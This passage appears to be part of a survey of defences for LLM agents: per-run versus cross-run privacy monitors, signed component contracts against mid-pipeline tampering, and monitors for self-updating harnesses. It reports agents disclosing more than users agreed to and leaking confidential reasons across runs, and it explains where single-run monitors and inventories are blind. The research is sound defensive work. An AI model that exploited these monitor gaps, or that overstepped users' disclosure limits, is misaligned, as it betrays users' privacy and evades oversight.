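*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied two versions of this problem. In the first, an agent has permission for each disclosure from a calendar, but the disclosures together exceed what the user agreed to. An agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded this limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every failure and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit.

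The second version is harder because the violation appears only when someone compares two runs. A user lets a scheduling assistant share when they are free, but not why they are busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, that slot is a confidential interview, everything else is the same, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference suggests that the assistant used the confidential reason.

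The policy here requires runs with the same free and busy slots to produce the same offer. A single run can't violate it because there is no second offer to compare, so flagging a run on its own is always a false alarm. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor limited to one run must either miss every leak of this kind or raise false alarms, however capable its model is.

Nine model judges reviewed ten such scenarios three times each. When the judges reviewed one action at a time, eight of them approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked an action in three trials. All nine caught an obvious violation every time, so the approvals weren't simply due to leniency. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17.

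The first result was almost inevitable, because a judge can't compare an action with a run it hasn't received. The second overstates how easy detection would be. An agent whose answers vary between runs may offer different slots by chance, so one mismatched pair doesn't prove a leak. A company would need many runs, and its conclusion would still be statistical.

Preventing the reasons from influencing the offer may be easier than detecting their influence. They can't influence it if the component that writes the offer receives only the free and busy times. This requires an extra model run and rules out any legitimate use of the reasons.

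Solvers can also help here, but the formula has to describe a sequence of actions, or two whole runs, instead of one event. The researchers' tool searches for a case in which every action passes its own check but the overall policy fails. On one small model of a calendar agent, it found the shortest such sequence in under a tenth of a second, for sequences of up to 12 actions.

### CONTINUITY: contracts between successive checks

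Rule analysis assumes that the action a check judges is the one that takes place, but this fails when a component changes the action after a check has approved it. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) addresses this problem by giving each component in a chain a contract. The contract lists what the component needs from earlier components, what it guarantees to later ones, which fields it must not change and how it may change others.

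Before deployment, a tool checks that each component's needs are met by the components before it or by the original request. This can catch a bad order that a comparison of rules would miss, such as one where a component runs before the policy gateway whose approval it needs. However, the tool can only check needs that developers have declared. Xia and colleagues note that in the DeepSeek Harness failure, where an approval plugin cut off a policy check, neither plugin declared a dependency on the other.

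While the agent is running, the system enforces the contracts as follows:

1. A trusted authority signs a grant that limits what the task may do.
2. Each component signs a record of what it received, changed and passed on.
3. A verifier works out the changes for itself. It rejects a change to a protected field unless the contract permits that kind of change and a separate trusted source confirms the new value.
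4. The verifier issues a single-use permit for the exact final action.
5. Just before the action takes place, the software confirms that the permit is unused and unexpired, that the policy hasn't changed and that nobody has revoked the grant.

Suppose a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and the next component looks up the merchant's bank account. An attacker who controls that component can substitute another account and validly sign the result. A permit issued afterwards would match the attacker's payment exactly. Step 3 stops the payment because the trusted directory doesn't confirm the account. Step 3 would also stop the billing template from adding an account number after Rule A had approved the email, if the contract protected the email's text.

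Step 5 matters most when an action has to wait for something, such as an employee's approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that permission from an early gateway isn't enough to make a delayed action safe.

Zheng and Yang simulated 2,560 attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in four kinds of task. None succeeded against the full system, which also completed all 700 harmless tasks and held 200 ambiguous ones for further confirmation. A setup with a policy gateway and a final permit, but no check on what happened between them, let 65.6% of the attacks through. The full process took about 7 milliseconds.

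These figures show that the system handles the faults it was designed for. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, chose the faults themselves, and the tests didn't use a language model or real services. The system also relies on its directory being correct, so a wrong entry there would pass every check.

It also can't stop an action that doesn't require a permit, such as an email sent directly by a shell command. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) addresses this gap by making an inventory of the buttons, commands and programming interfaces that can produce an effect, then proving that each listed route passes through a check. Any route missing from the inventory remains uncovered.

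### Monitoring a harness that changes itself

A company has to repeat these checks whenever its software changes, and some agents now change their own software by updating their memory, prompts, skills and tools as they gain experience. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether two updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In its example, an agent's rules let an authorized group use certain bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to those the group can use. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, but the two together do.

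The researchers ran each task with no update, with each update alone and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with both updates but safe in the other three cases, and they excluded updates that made the agent worse at its task. The table shows how many pairs of updates failed and how many failures remained with a monitor the researchers designed.

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Failures without the monitor | Failures with the monitor |
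|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1 |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every pair was safe. Comparing pairs can find every conflict between allow and deny rules, but it can miss dangerous combinations of updates.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so the monitor keeps a map of which memories, prompts, skills and tools might affect one another. After an update, the software adds likely combinations near the changed item, and a small language model removes the implausible ones. When an agent is using every item in a mapped combination, the monitor checks the next action before it takes effect, but the monitor doesn't check combinations missing from the map, even dangerous ones.

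The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds and left one failure across the three benchmarks, compared with three failures for the monitor. Even 20 seconds is a long delay for a customer waiting in a chat. If only developers can change the harness, a company can avoid the delay by testing the combined updates before each release.
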